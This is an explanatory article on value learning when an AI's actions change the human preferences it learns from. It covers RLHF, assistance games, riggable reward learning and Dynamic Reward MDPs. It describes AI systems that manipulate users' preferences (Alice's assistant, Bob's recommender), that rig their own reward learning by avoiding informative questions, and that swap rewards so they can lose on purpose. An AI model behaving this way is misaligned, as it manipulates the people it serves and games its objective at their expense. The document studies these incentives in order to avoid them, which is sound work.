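# Preference change and endogenous targets in value learning

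## What it means for a learned target to depend on the learner

Value learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or words, so that a machine can act on it. The preferences that the machine should serve are its target. Most work in the field assumes that the target already exists when the machine starts learning and stays fixed while it learns. But the machine's advice, its selection of what to show and even its questions can change what the person wants. When this happens, the target is endogenous, meaning that it depends partly on what the learner does.

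*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a woman called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any request for unhealthy food that she makes in future. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant cannot obey both the earlier and the later instructions. It can side with the earlier Alice, who foresaw this request, or with the later Alice, who is asking now. The choice is hard even though the assistant did not cause her change of mind.

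In a second version, developers train the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, ignores her original wishes and supports her unhealthy routine. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the first request might be horrified by the outcome and call it manipulation. The assistant accurately serves the preferences of the later Alice, which it helped to shape.

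### Where the standard models hold the reward fixed

A person prefers one outcome to another if they rank it higher. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace how AI researchers adopted two ideas from economics. The first is that people's choices reveal these rankings. The second is that a single number per outcome, its utility, can represent any ranking that obeys certain axioms of rationality. Real people choose inconsistently, so the usual model in machine learning makes the probability of a choice rise exponentially with its expected utility. People in this model choose better options more often, but not always.

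A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step of a course of action. It is part of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting over time, which also includes a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and after many episodes it learns to switch the heater on when the room is cold. Its actions change the room's temperature but not the target, because standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as a static part of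 the environment. This model cannot represent a thermostat that could also keep the occupants comfortable by persuading them to like 60°F.

Nobody can write down a reward function for a good conversation, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns one. People compare a language model's answers and mark which they prefer. Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a network that scores any answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the standard recipe in 2022, used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 prompts in the final stage, which adjusts the language model. The reward model records what the labelers preferred when they were asked. In the standard setup, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer are a whole episode, and the answer has no effect on the next prompt.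 The mathematics therefore leaves out any change the answer makes to the person who writes that prompt. Treating examples as independent is doubtful even within the comparison data, since labelers' preferences can shift as they work through a long series of them.

The assistance game gives the person a larger role. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. In one example, a number θ between 0 and 1 measures how much the human cares about paperclips relative to staples, and a batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The human goes first and can make only two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.5,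 the mixed batch is best, because it is worth 50 and 90 of either kind is worth 45. Once θ exceeds 5/9, 90 paperclips are best. The robot's only evidence about θ is the human's two items, so the human has a reason to choose items that teach the robot about θ.

This formulation removes much of the worry about machines with mistaken goals, because the robot's aim is always the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. But the definition makes the reward parameters, θ, static. They are drawn at random at the start, and neither player can change them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows for about 10<sup>400</sup> possible settings of these parameters, but still draws one before play begins.

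*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes this assumption. It lets the human's preference differ in every round, provided the whole sequence is fixed before the game. It also proves that learning can fail without that condition. In one such game, the assistant scores a point for naming the human's current preference, but the human has one fewer signal than there are preferences. The human and assistant choose their strategies independently, so in every round there is some preference that they would communicate correctly at most half the time. An adversary who has watched the play so far can pick that preference. With three possible preferences, the pair gets at most half the rounds right on average, whereas the best fixed pair of strategies, chosen in hindsight, would have got at least two thirds right. This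 average shortfall, called regret, never shrinks with experience.

The theorem shows how much the guarantee depends on the condition that preferences do not change in response to the assistant, though they may change for other reasons. It does not show that assisting people whose preferences change is hopeless, because real people do not choose their wants to confound an assistant.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that current methods assume fixed preferences in two ways, either by adopting a fixed set of values at the outset or by personalizing to the user. A personalized system takes the user's currently inferred preferences as its target and keeps updating them. Frequent updates would let it follow Alice from health food to fast food, but it would not learn from them that its own reassurance had led her to switch.

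### The estimate, the expression and the want

Discussions of "changing preferences" in value learning conflate what the person wants, what the person expresses, and the assistant's estimate of what the person wants. Any of these can change during learning, and the office-supplies game shows how much it matters which one does.

Suppose θ stays at 0.5. The human happens to make two paperclips, and the robot estimates θ at about 0.8. It makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 45 to the human, whereas the mixed batch would have been worth 50. Only the robot's estimate has changed, so this is an ordinary error that more evidence would correct.

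Now suppose the robot had earlier put the staple wire out of reach. The human makes two paperclips because they cannot make anything else, and the robot draws the same wrong conclusion. The human's wants have not changed, but the robot has changed how the human acts on them. More evidence of the same kind would not help, because the robot's own action has biased it.

In the final case, the robot praises paperclips so effectively that θ itself rises to 0.9, which the original game does not allow. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 81 under the human's new preferences and 45 under the old ones. The mixed batch would have been worth 50 under either set of preferences.

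Only this last case makes the target endogenous in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the assistant causes a genuine preference change, a change in what the person ultimately wants. Tastes that shift with age also give the assistant a moving target, but one that moves independently of it, like the sequence that nature fixes in advance. When only the expression of a preference shifts, the assistant's actions still affect the evidence it learns from and can mislead it, but what the person wants stays the same. A better question could then reveal those original wants, whereas after a genuine preference change it would reveal only the new ones.

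With real people, it is harder to separate what they express from what they want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that people's answers depend on how they are asked. People favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, and their stated preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. The framing experiments alone do not quite establish that, since a question can affect an answer without having any lasting effect on the person. Studies of choice come closer to establishing it. People who have just chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more, mainly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

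Moral judgments that change over time raise the same difficulty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines such changes in people whose judgments are used as feedback for an AI system. Some changes may be authentic revisions of moral reasoning and others may be noise, and the right response depends on what caused the change. A training method that is robust to noise will do harm if it discards a considered change of mind.

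Existing techniques do not separate preferences from other influences on behavior. Carroll and colleagues point out that reward learning may wrongly infer a preference for sensational headlines from a click on one, or infer from an unskilled player's chess moves that the player is trying to lose. Because of this limit on what can be measured, they work with a broader notion, the person's cognitive state, also written θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates outcomes at a given moment, including preferences, beliefs and moods. They still think that a person's reward function has generally not changed when they decline a second breakfast because they are full, or change a request only because they have learned a new fact.

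Alice's story leaves open whether her wants changed or only her beliefs. If the assistant soothed her by suggesting that fast food wouldn't harm her, she may value her health as much as before, and her new request rests on a false belief. If she has come to care less about her health, her wants have changed. Her satisfaction could be equally high in both cases, so an assistant trained on satisfaction would have no incentive to tell them apart.

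### A measuring rod that changes with the table

Economists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Welfare economics, which asks whether one arrangement leaves people better off than another, has traditionally relied on people's own preferences rather than an outside judgment of which goods are worth having. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) describes what happens to this approach if the economy shapes those preferences. It becomes like measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the length of the table. A person used to one basket of goods may prefer it to a second, but prefer the second after getting used to that one, so the measure can favor whichever basket the person is already used to.

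He believes that this is why economists kept the assumption of fixed tastes for so long. His example is a 1977 paper in which George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed that everyone has the same preferences and that these never change. His account of his colleagues' motives is conjecture, but the logical difficulty is real, and it also arises in value learning. The regret calculation for assistance games, for instance, scores every alternative strategy against the same sequence of preferences. If preferences respond to play, a different strategy would have led to different preferences, so the calculation no longer measures how well that strategy would have done.

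The comparison with a measuring rod understates the difficulty in one respect, because training selects policies for their measured score, while nobody chooses tables for their effect on the rod. If an action raises the score by changing the person who supplies it, training can favor that action as readily as one that improves the person's circumstances.

Von Weizsäcker observes that someone who knew how a rod's length varied with the table might still measure tables with it. He argues that human preferences follow a suitable law, in which people resist a change beforehand, then adapt to it and resist going back. Carroll and colleagues find, however, that even if the designer knows every reward function a person might come to have and exactly how the AI's actions lead from one to another, this knowledge does not settle the choice among those functions. The two positions are compatible, because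 von Weizsäcker needs preferences to follow a particular kind of law, while Carroll and colleagues allow them to change in any way. Much therefore depends on how people's preferences actually change.

Whether a learner gains from moving its target depends on the objective and on what the assistant can do. In the office-supplies game, an objective that counts the human's later preferences rewards the robot for praising paperclips, giving it 81 instead of 50, while an objective that counts the original preferences penalizes the robot for it.

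The other question is which preferences should be used to judge the result. More detailed modeling does not answer it. Even if a single reward function depends on both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state, it must still score an action that changes Alice's cognitive state by her earlier evaluation of that action, her later one, or some mixture. Carroll and colleagues note that the formalism does not determine which. Whoever writes the function has to decide whether Alice's contentment with her fast food counts in the assistant's favor.

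## Discovering a preference and changing it

A person who ordered steak last year and orders fish this year may have learned that steak was bad for their heart, tried fish and found that they liked it, or slowly come to like it. In the first case they wanted a healthy heart all along, and in the second they already had a liking for fish that they had not noticed. An assistant could take these unchanged preferences as its target. In the third case the liking itself is new.

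Tan and colleagues list the main ways in which preferences change. New information usually changes only what a person wants as a means to something else. Someone who takes the bus because they think it is faster will switch to the train when they see from the timetable that the train is faster, but their goal of arriving early stays the same. Learning by experience also leaves the target of value learning fixed if the experience only shows the person what they like. Reflection leaves it fixed when the person works out what their existing values imply for a new case, but reflection can also lead them to revise those values.

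Other changes leave no such target. Tastes drift for no particular reason. People adapt to what is available, which can produce resigned preferences, where they want less because their options are poor. They also change their values on purpose, for example by practicing an art to appreciate it better. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, transform what a person cares about in ways they could not have judged beforehand.

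### What a person would want if they knew more

If people's preferences shifted only because they learned more, value learning would have a straightforward fix. The assistant would serve a person's informed preferences, the ones they would have if they knew more, instead of the preferences their choices reveal. To do this, it would need a model that separates what the person wants from what they believe. It would infer both from their behavior, then act on the wants and correct for the false beliefs. Tan and colleagues suggest that the same approach might extend to reflection. A model of people as reasoners with limited time could estimate what they would come to want if they thought for longer.

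This repair works if Alice asks for fast food because of a false belief, but not if she has come to care less about her health, because then there is no mistake to correct. Her informed preferences were different last year, and neither set is better informed than the other. Tan and colleagues argue that the repair fails for drift, deliberate change and transformation for this reason. An assistant that simply served current preferences might shift them in undesirable ways, and avoiding that would require an account of which influences are legitimate.

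Even cases that look like learning can be hard to classify, because people often need experience to become informed. Someone who wants to know whether they like opera has to hear several operas, and hearing them may change their taste. What they would want if informed then depends on which experiences inform them.

### Observing someone who is still learning

The formal models of a learning human concern discovery, so they assume the person has a fixed reward function but does not yet know it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among levers with unknown payouts. The human learns from the payouts, while a helping robot sees which levers the human pulls but not the payouts. People who play better alone do not always do better with the robot's help. A person can gain more from the robot if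 their choices communicate more about the payouts they have seen.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) showed why a learner's choices can be unusually informative. For example, two buttons might each deliver an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to favor either button, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A person who is still learning presses one, gets a banana, and becomes more likely to press it again if they like bananas and less likely if they don't. An observer who sees the fruit and the next press can infer the person's taste.

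But the observer needs to know that the person is learning. In a simulated grid with 25 possible reward functions, a random guess has a 4% chance of being right. Giles and Chan found that an observer who wrongly assumed a learner's behavior was settled gave the true function barely more than 4% probability after 181 demonstrations. Observers who allowed for learning did much better in most cases, even when they had some details of the learning process wrong.

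*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves what an observer can recover in general. In each round t, a learner chooses an action a<sub>t</sub> and receives its reward, R\*(a<sub>t</sub>). The observer sees only the actions and must estimate R\*, which never changes. One example is a film service whose user tries several genres before deciding that they like thrillers most.

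The first model of the learner assumes only that its total regret over T rounds, measured against always taking the best action, is at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. Its average regret therefore vanishes in the long run. The predictor can then find good actions by predicting that the best action is whichever one the learner took last. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 + f(T).

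No method can guarantee more than this for every such learner. Suppose the user watches thrillers every night. They have no regret whether they like only thrillers or like all films equally. Their choices are the same in both cases, so any estimate of how much they like comedies must be wrong in at least one. The predictor's total error then grows in proportion to the number of rounds. For the same reason, the predictor cannot reliably predict how often the user would choose each genre if they chose noisily.

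The second model assumes the usual exponential form of noisy choice, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(βR̂<sub>t</sub>(a)). Here R̂<sub>t</sub> is the learner's current estimate of the rewards, and β measures how closely its choices follow that estimate. The estimates must also approach the true rewards R\*, with a total error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The learner settles into the Boltzmann policy for R\*, so it still sometimes chooses inferior actions. These choices are useful to the predictor because the learner makes them more often when the actions are only slightly inferior.

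The predictor estimates the reward of each action a as (1/β) log p(a) plus a constant, where p(a) is the share of rounds in which the learner chose a. If the learner's total error grows like √T, then with high probability the predictor's total error grows roughly like √(T log T) once every action has appeared, so its average error shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a related bound on the error in predicted choice probabilities.

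Both guarantees depend on R\* staying fixed and on the predictor only observing. If a film service's suggestions made the user like thrillers more, the user's choices could settle in the same way. The calculation would then return the new preference as if the user had held it from the start.

In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues let the robot influence the person. They represent the person's current understanding as a set of numbers that changes with what the person sees and does, including the effects of the robot's actions. The robot learns from demonstrations how these numbers change and uses this to plan its actions. In a study with a robot arm, this helped teach participants to operate the arm better.

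The numbers can describe the person's beliefs about the arm's inertia or the person's goal. Inertia has a true value, so we can judge whether the person has learned something about it. The same equation can track a goal that moves from one object to another, but it gives us no way to judge whether the second goal is correct.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of these models assume that people already have preferences to discover. A long line of research in psychology suggests that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this research to the people who rate AI answers. They distinguish a constructed preference, which draws on real considerations but varies with the context, from a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no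 opinion. Their evidence for non-attitudes goes back to 1964, when Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated.

A settled preference should survive a change of wording, recur on another day, and predict what the person does. Ghafouri and colleagues checked consistency in two existing collections of ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This may have removed people with different views as well as noise, but it still shows that a system's target can depend on whose answers its developers treat as preferences.

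In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when someone changes their answers. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the page asking for an explanation showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One praised the substituted response for a detail that was missing from the one they had picked.

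Some participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, so failing to notice a swap does not prove that a person had no preference. Wu's experiment did not measure lasting effects, but Wu cites earlier studies that found them. People whose choices between faces had been secretly switched carried the false choice into later decisions, and reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. In those cases, asking for a preference and misreporting the answer seems to have changed the preference.

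The constructed view still allows for a fixed target. Tan and colleagues suggest that people first judge options by separate values, such as health and cost, then weigh those judgments against each other where they can, and then decide. A question that draws attention to cost could reverse someone's choice without changing how much they value health or cost. A value learner might therefore try to learn the values instead of the choices. This would fail where the person has no settled way of weighing two values, because no complete ranking would exist to recover.

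### Teaching people which rule to follow

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed people's answers. A learning algorithm has to assume some rule by which people turn their rewards into preferences, and it will learn the wrong rewards if people follow a different rule. Researchers usually respond by looking for a more accurate rule, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow the one the algorithm already assumes.

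Participants learned a game in which a van crosses a grid, including how many points each event was worth. They then compared pairs of short paths. One rule is to choose the path with the higher score so far. The other is to choose the path with less regret, which in most versions of the game is the one that leaves the higher possible final score.

These rules can conflict. Suppose that each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. One three-move path has two coins and ends eight moves from the destination. Another three-move path has no coins and ends two moves away. The first path has the higher score so far, −1 against −3, but the second has the higher possible final score, 45 against 41.

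In one experiment, with 39 to 43 people per group, the researchers displayed each path's score or regret beside it. In a second, with 10 people per group, they trained people to apply one of the rules, and in a follow-up they tested whether the training carried over to a different game. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that rule.

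| Intervention | Score so far | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

In a third experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers slightly but significantly towards the score so far, while asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version with an element of chance, a question meant to move answers towards one rule moved them significantly towards another.

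These experiments changed people's answers but give no evidence that they changed what people wanted. All the groups in an experiment learned the same point values, and the researchers designed the interventions to leave those values unchanged. After training, they asked one group which path had the highest score so far, a question people could answer correctly whatever they preferred. That group's agreement with the rule averaged only 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3 for people who had learned the regret rule. Some members of the group apparently applied a rule they did not fully accept. The design was also poorly suited to detecting a change in wants, because the researchers had supplied the wants as points.

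### Reversals without an assistant

People also change their answers when nobody is steering them. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the years of life they stood to gain, their number of dependent children and any violent crimes. The sessions took place over up to two weeks, and each contained 60 choices. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

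When participants faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient. The researchers argue that the reversals are more than random noise, because they were more common when a participant found the choice difficult, relied on more facts or took longer to decide.

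That argument is not conclusive, because a person with a fixed preference who chooses noisily will also reverse most often when two options are close in value. The measure combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it cannot show by itself that anyone changed their mind between sessions.

A second measure gives better evidence of change. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how closely the predictions of models from different sessions matched on new cases. The match worsened as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Pure noise should produce the same mismatch however far apart the sessions are.

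This instability made people harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. In the unstable group, networks trained on a single session also became less accurate as people made more choices after it. This decline was significant for three of the four training sessions tested and narrowly missed significance for the other. The decline was smaller among the remaining participants.

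The researchers count a change as legitimate if it comes from reflection or greater experience with the problem, and as noise if it comes from tiredness or wandering attention. But they could not sort their participants this way. People with steady answers came to rely on fewer facts over time, which might mean they had worked out what mattered to them or were saving effort. People with unsteady answers continued to use many facts, perhaps because they had not yet formed a view or because they thought each case deserved full consideration. The researchers conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

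### From three jazz sessions to eight

A smaller example shows the limits of the evidence from choices. Suppose a person picks jazz in 3 of 10 sessions with a music assistant. After a month of the assistant's suggestions, they pick it in 8 of 10. Chance could explain the change. If the 11 jazz sessions had fallen at random among the 20, a gap at least this wide would appear about 7% of the time.

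If the change is real, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 converts each share into a value for jazz relative to everything else. The value is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing it, which is −0.85 at first and 1.39 later. At least three explanations fit these figures:

- **Discovery:** Jazz was worth 1.39 to this person all along, but they hardly knew it and their initial guess was −0.85.
- **Habit:** Jazz was worth −0.85 to them at first, and a month of regular listening raised its value to 1.39.
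- **Pressure:** Jazz is still worth −0.85 to them, but the suggestions add about 2.2 to its pull, perhaps by putting it at the top of the screen.

Each explanation gives a probability of 0.3 before the suggestions and 0.8 after them, so all three fit the 20 sessions equally well, as they would 2,000 similar sessions. Yet they imply different targets. The assistant should play plenty of jazz under discovery but little under pressure. Under habit, the person's wants have changed, so someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later ones should count. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes the same ambiguity in systems that repeatedly learn from their users. It is hard to know whether the system has learned about the users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

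Stopping the suggestions would test for pressure. If the person immediately returned to about three jazz sessions in ten, the suggestions were probably responsible. Ten more sessions would usually be enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3 from one of 0.8, but not to detect a gradual decline. Such a decline would favor habit as the explanation, if the taste fades when the listening stops. The consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would also help, because someone who wants jazz should still choose it when it appears lower on the list or when the assistant words the offer differently.

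Discovery and habit are harder to tell apart, because both end with a person who likes jazz. Ratings made during each session could help. If the person discovered a liking for jazz, their ratings should be high from the first few sessions, and they should choose it more often once they realize they enjoy it. If the liking came from habit, the ratings should start low and rise as the music becomes familiar. An experiment could also randomly assign similar people to receive suggestions of jazz, suggestions of folk, or none. If interest in folk rose as much in the folk group as interest in jazz did in the jazz group, and stayed high after the suggestions stopped, repetition would be a better explanation than a hidden liking for one genre. The group without suggestions would show how much tastes drift without them.

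Asking people afterwards why they chose jazz would be weaker evidence, because Wu's participants readily explained choices they had never made. But in the model of *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), recommending something to observe a person's taste also changes that taste, so a few jazz tracks played as a test of discovery might start a habit. Designers who want to distinguish discovery from change therefore need ratings from the first session onwards, because after a month of suggestions the person can no longer hear jazz as a newcomer.

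## How a learner can gain from changing what it learns

Even a designer who could always tell discovery from change would need to know whether training favors one over the other. Training can favor change when a learner's score depends on its final target and its own actions help determine that target.

In one example, a household robot's job is either cooking or washing, and the robot can set the job itself by pushing a lever. Cooking two pizzas earns a reward of 1 if the job is cooking, cleaning up a patch of mud earns 0.5 if the job is washing, and each move subtracts 0.05 under either job. If nobody pushes the lever, the robot treats the two jobs as equally likely. The pizzas are one move away, and the lever is three moves beyond them.

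| Plan | Score if the job is cooking | Score if the job is washing | Score the robot maximizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, then push the lever to "cooking" | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

A robot that maximizes the score in the last column will cook, then walk to the lever and push it to make cooking its job. The walk lowers both candidate rewards by 0.15, so the robot would do better under either one if it stopped after cooking. It makes the walk anyway because pushing the lever changes which reward counts toward its score.

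### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, work out when a learner can gain in this way. Their agent acts for a fixed number of steps in an environment μ that it may not fully know, and its actions and observations make up a history h. A learning process, ρ, gives each candidate reward function R a probability once the history is complete. The value of a policy π is then

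V(π) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π) Σ<sub>R</sub> P(R | h, ρ) R(h).

The history a policy produces determines both how much reward each reward function R assigns and how probable each R is. An agent can therefore raise V by earning more reward, or by producing a history that makes an easier reward function more probable.

In the running example, a child choosing between banking and medicine asks one parent, whose answer determines which career is right. Banking is easier to succeed in, so it is worth 10 if it is the right career, while medicine is worth 1 if it is the right one. Whether asking a parent counts as learning depends on what the parents would say.

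Suppose that the parents agree with each other, but the child does not know which career they favor. The answer is then a fact about the family, and the child discovers it by asking either parent. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h).

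All the history can do is show the agent which environment it is in.

If the child knows that the mother will say banking and the father medicine, choosing whom to ask is the same as choosing a career. This process is riggable, meaning the expected reward function at the end depends on the agent's policy. A process is unriggable if, from every point in the history, that expectation is the same for every policy.

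Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss between banking and medicine, the child has an even chance of either career whichever parent they ask, so they cannot make one career more likely by choosing whom to ask. But in a family where the mother would say banking and the father medicine, that choice determines the answer, so no fact about the family settles the right career before the child asks.

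An agent can exploit this gap. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that color. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the colors. Whether or not it swaps, the goal is a white victory with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will always swap, because it then earns its reward by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

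Unriggability rules out the household robot's mistake. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never picks a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative by every candidate reward. An agent with a riggable process may behave sensibly with its actual rewards, but some relabeling of the candidate rewards would always lead it to pick such a policy, so the fault lies in the learning process.

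They also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is rich enough, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function as some uninfluenceable one. This offers limited reassurance, because the matching uninfluenceable process can contain reward functions that nobody proposed. In the example of the child facing two coin tosses, one such function is 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward.

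To see these problems in a learning system, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid. Money lay one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south, the father stood one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Every step cost 0.1. The researchers stipulated that the mother's answer was the correct one, and the agents' behavior depended on what they knew about the parents:

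- An agent that knew the mother would say banking and the father medicine walked to the mother to hear the answer, then back to the money. It earned 9.5, when going straight to the money would have earned 9.9.
- An agent that knew both parents would say medicine avoided them. Unasked, it remained formally undecided between the careers, so it could take the money and score half of 10, less 0.1 for the step. Its score was 4.9 by its own measure and −0.1 by the correct one.
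- An agent facing two independent answers asked the father, because he was nearer. It expected 5.2 by its own measure, but the correct figure was 2.45, because the mother disagreed with him half the time.

The agent that avoided both parents is the most worrying for value learning, because it gained by not learning. An assistant that scores well while unsure what a person wants would have a similar reason not to ask.

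### What a counterfactual target costs

The proposed repair is to define the target by what the process would have concluded if the agent had followed some fixed default policy instead. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. An agent told to maximize the reward that people would have written there had they never turned it on gains nothing by doing so, since its own message is no evidence of what theirs would have been. With π<sub>0</sub> as the default policy, the target becomes

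P(R | η, μ) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(h | π<sub>0</sub>, μ) P(R | h, ρ),

which depends only on the environment. The same construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so an agent that already knew her answer went straight to the money and earned the full 9.9.

This result depends on the designers' choice of default. If they had chosen a walk to the father, the same construction would have made his answer correct. They also have to define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, which is hard outside a grid. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who insists on an uninfluenceable process also gives up some ability to correct the agent later. They suggest looking for compromises that are nearly unriggable but easier to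 specify and modify.

For an assistant, the counterfactual target also excludes the assistant's good influence. Alice might revise her goals after her assistant shows her accurate evidence about her diet. Without the assistant, she would not have seen that evidence, so the target would still be her old goals.

The child in these examples only affects whose opinion counts, as a value learner does when it biases its own evidence. The parents never change their minds. When a person's wants do change, the person evaluates the same outcome differently before and after, and a model needs to keep both evaluations.

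### Reward functions that change with the person

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process for this purpose. A Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) consists of

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R<sub>θ</sub>⟩,

where S is the set of states of the world, A is the set of the AI's actions, and Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person could be in. The transition rule T(s<sub>t+1</sub>, θ<sub>t+1</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so an action can alter either. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), and any of these functions can score any step, including steps that the person takes while in a different cognitive state. When no single policy is best by all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

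To define influence, they compare a policy π with a policy of inaction, π<sub>noop</sub>. Over a horizon of H steps, π influences the person's reward function if

P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π) ≠ P(θ<sub>0</sub>, …, θ<sub>H−1</sub> | π<sub>noop</sub>).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences the reward function in this sense. If even one optimal policy lets the person's reward function develop as it would have otherwise, there is no such incentive.

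Influence is measured against inaction, not against the person's present wants, so preventing a change also counts as influence. An assistant that keeps someone enthusiastic about a hobby they would otherwise have dropped has influenced them. It can be hard to decide what counts as inaction. A recommender system has to show something, so in their clickbait example Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, though they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

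As Alice's case showed, making θ part of the state and using a single reward function does not settle which evaluation counts. The usual reading scores an action by the person's state at the time of the action, θ<sub>t</sub>, and ignores θ<sub>t+1</sub> without justification.

Carroll and colleagues prove that any DR-MDP can become an ordinary MDP once the designer has chosen a utility function over whole courses of events. The construction stores the entire history in the state and gives the utility as a reward at the end. Ordinary MDPs are therefore expressive enough, but the DR-MDP's separate reward functions make the designer's choice easier to see. For example, they can represent a person's current objection to a future in which someone has manipulated them and they are happy about it.

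### When converting Bob starts to pay

One answer to the question of who should judge is that each moment belongs to the person living through it. The real-time reward objective scores every step by the person's cognitive state at that step:

U<sub>RT</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>t</sub></sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>, s<sub>t+1</sub>), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement have nearly this objective, because each click depends on the user's preferences at the time.

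Carroll and colleagues consider a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Natural Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories, while converted Bob assigns +100. For doing nothing, natural Bob assigns 10 and converted Bob assigns −100. These last two values come from another of their examples, which they describe as mathematically identical.

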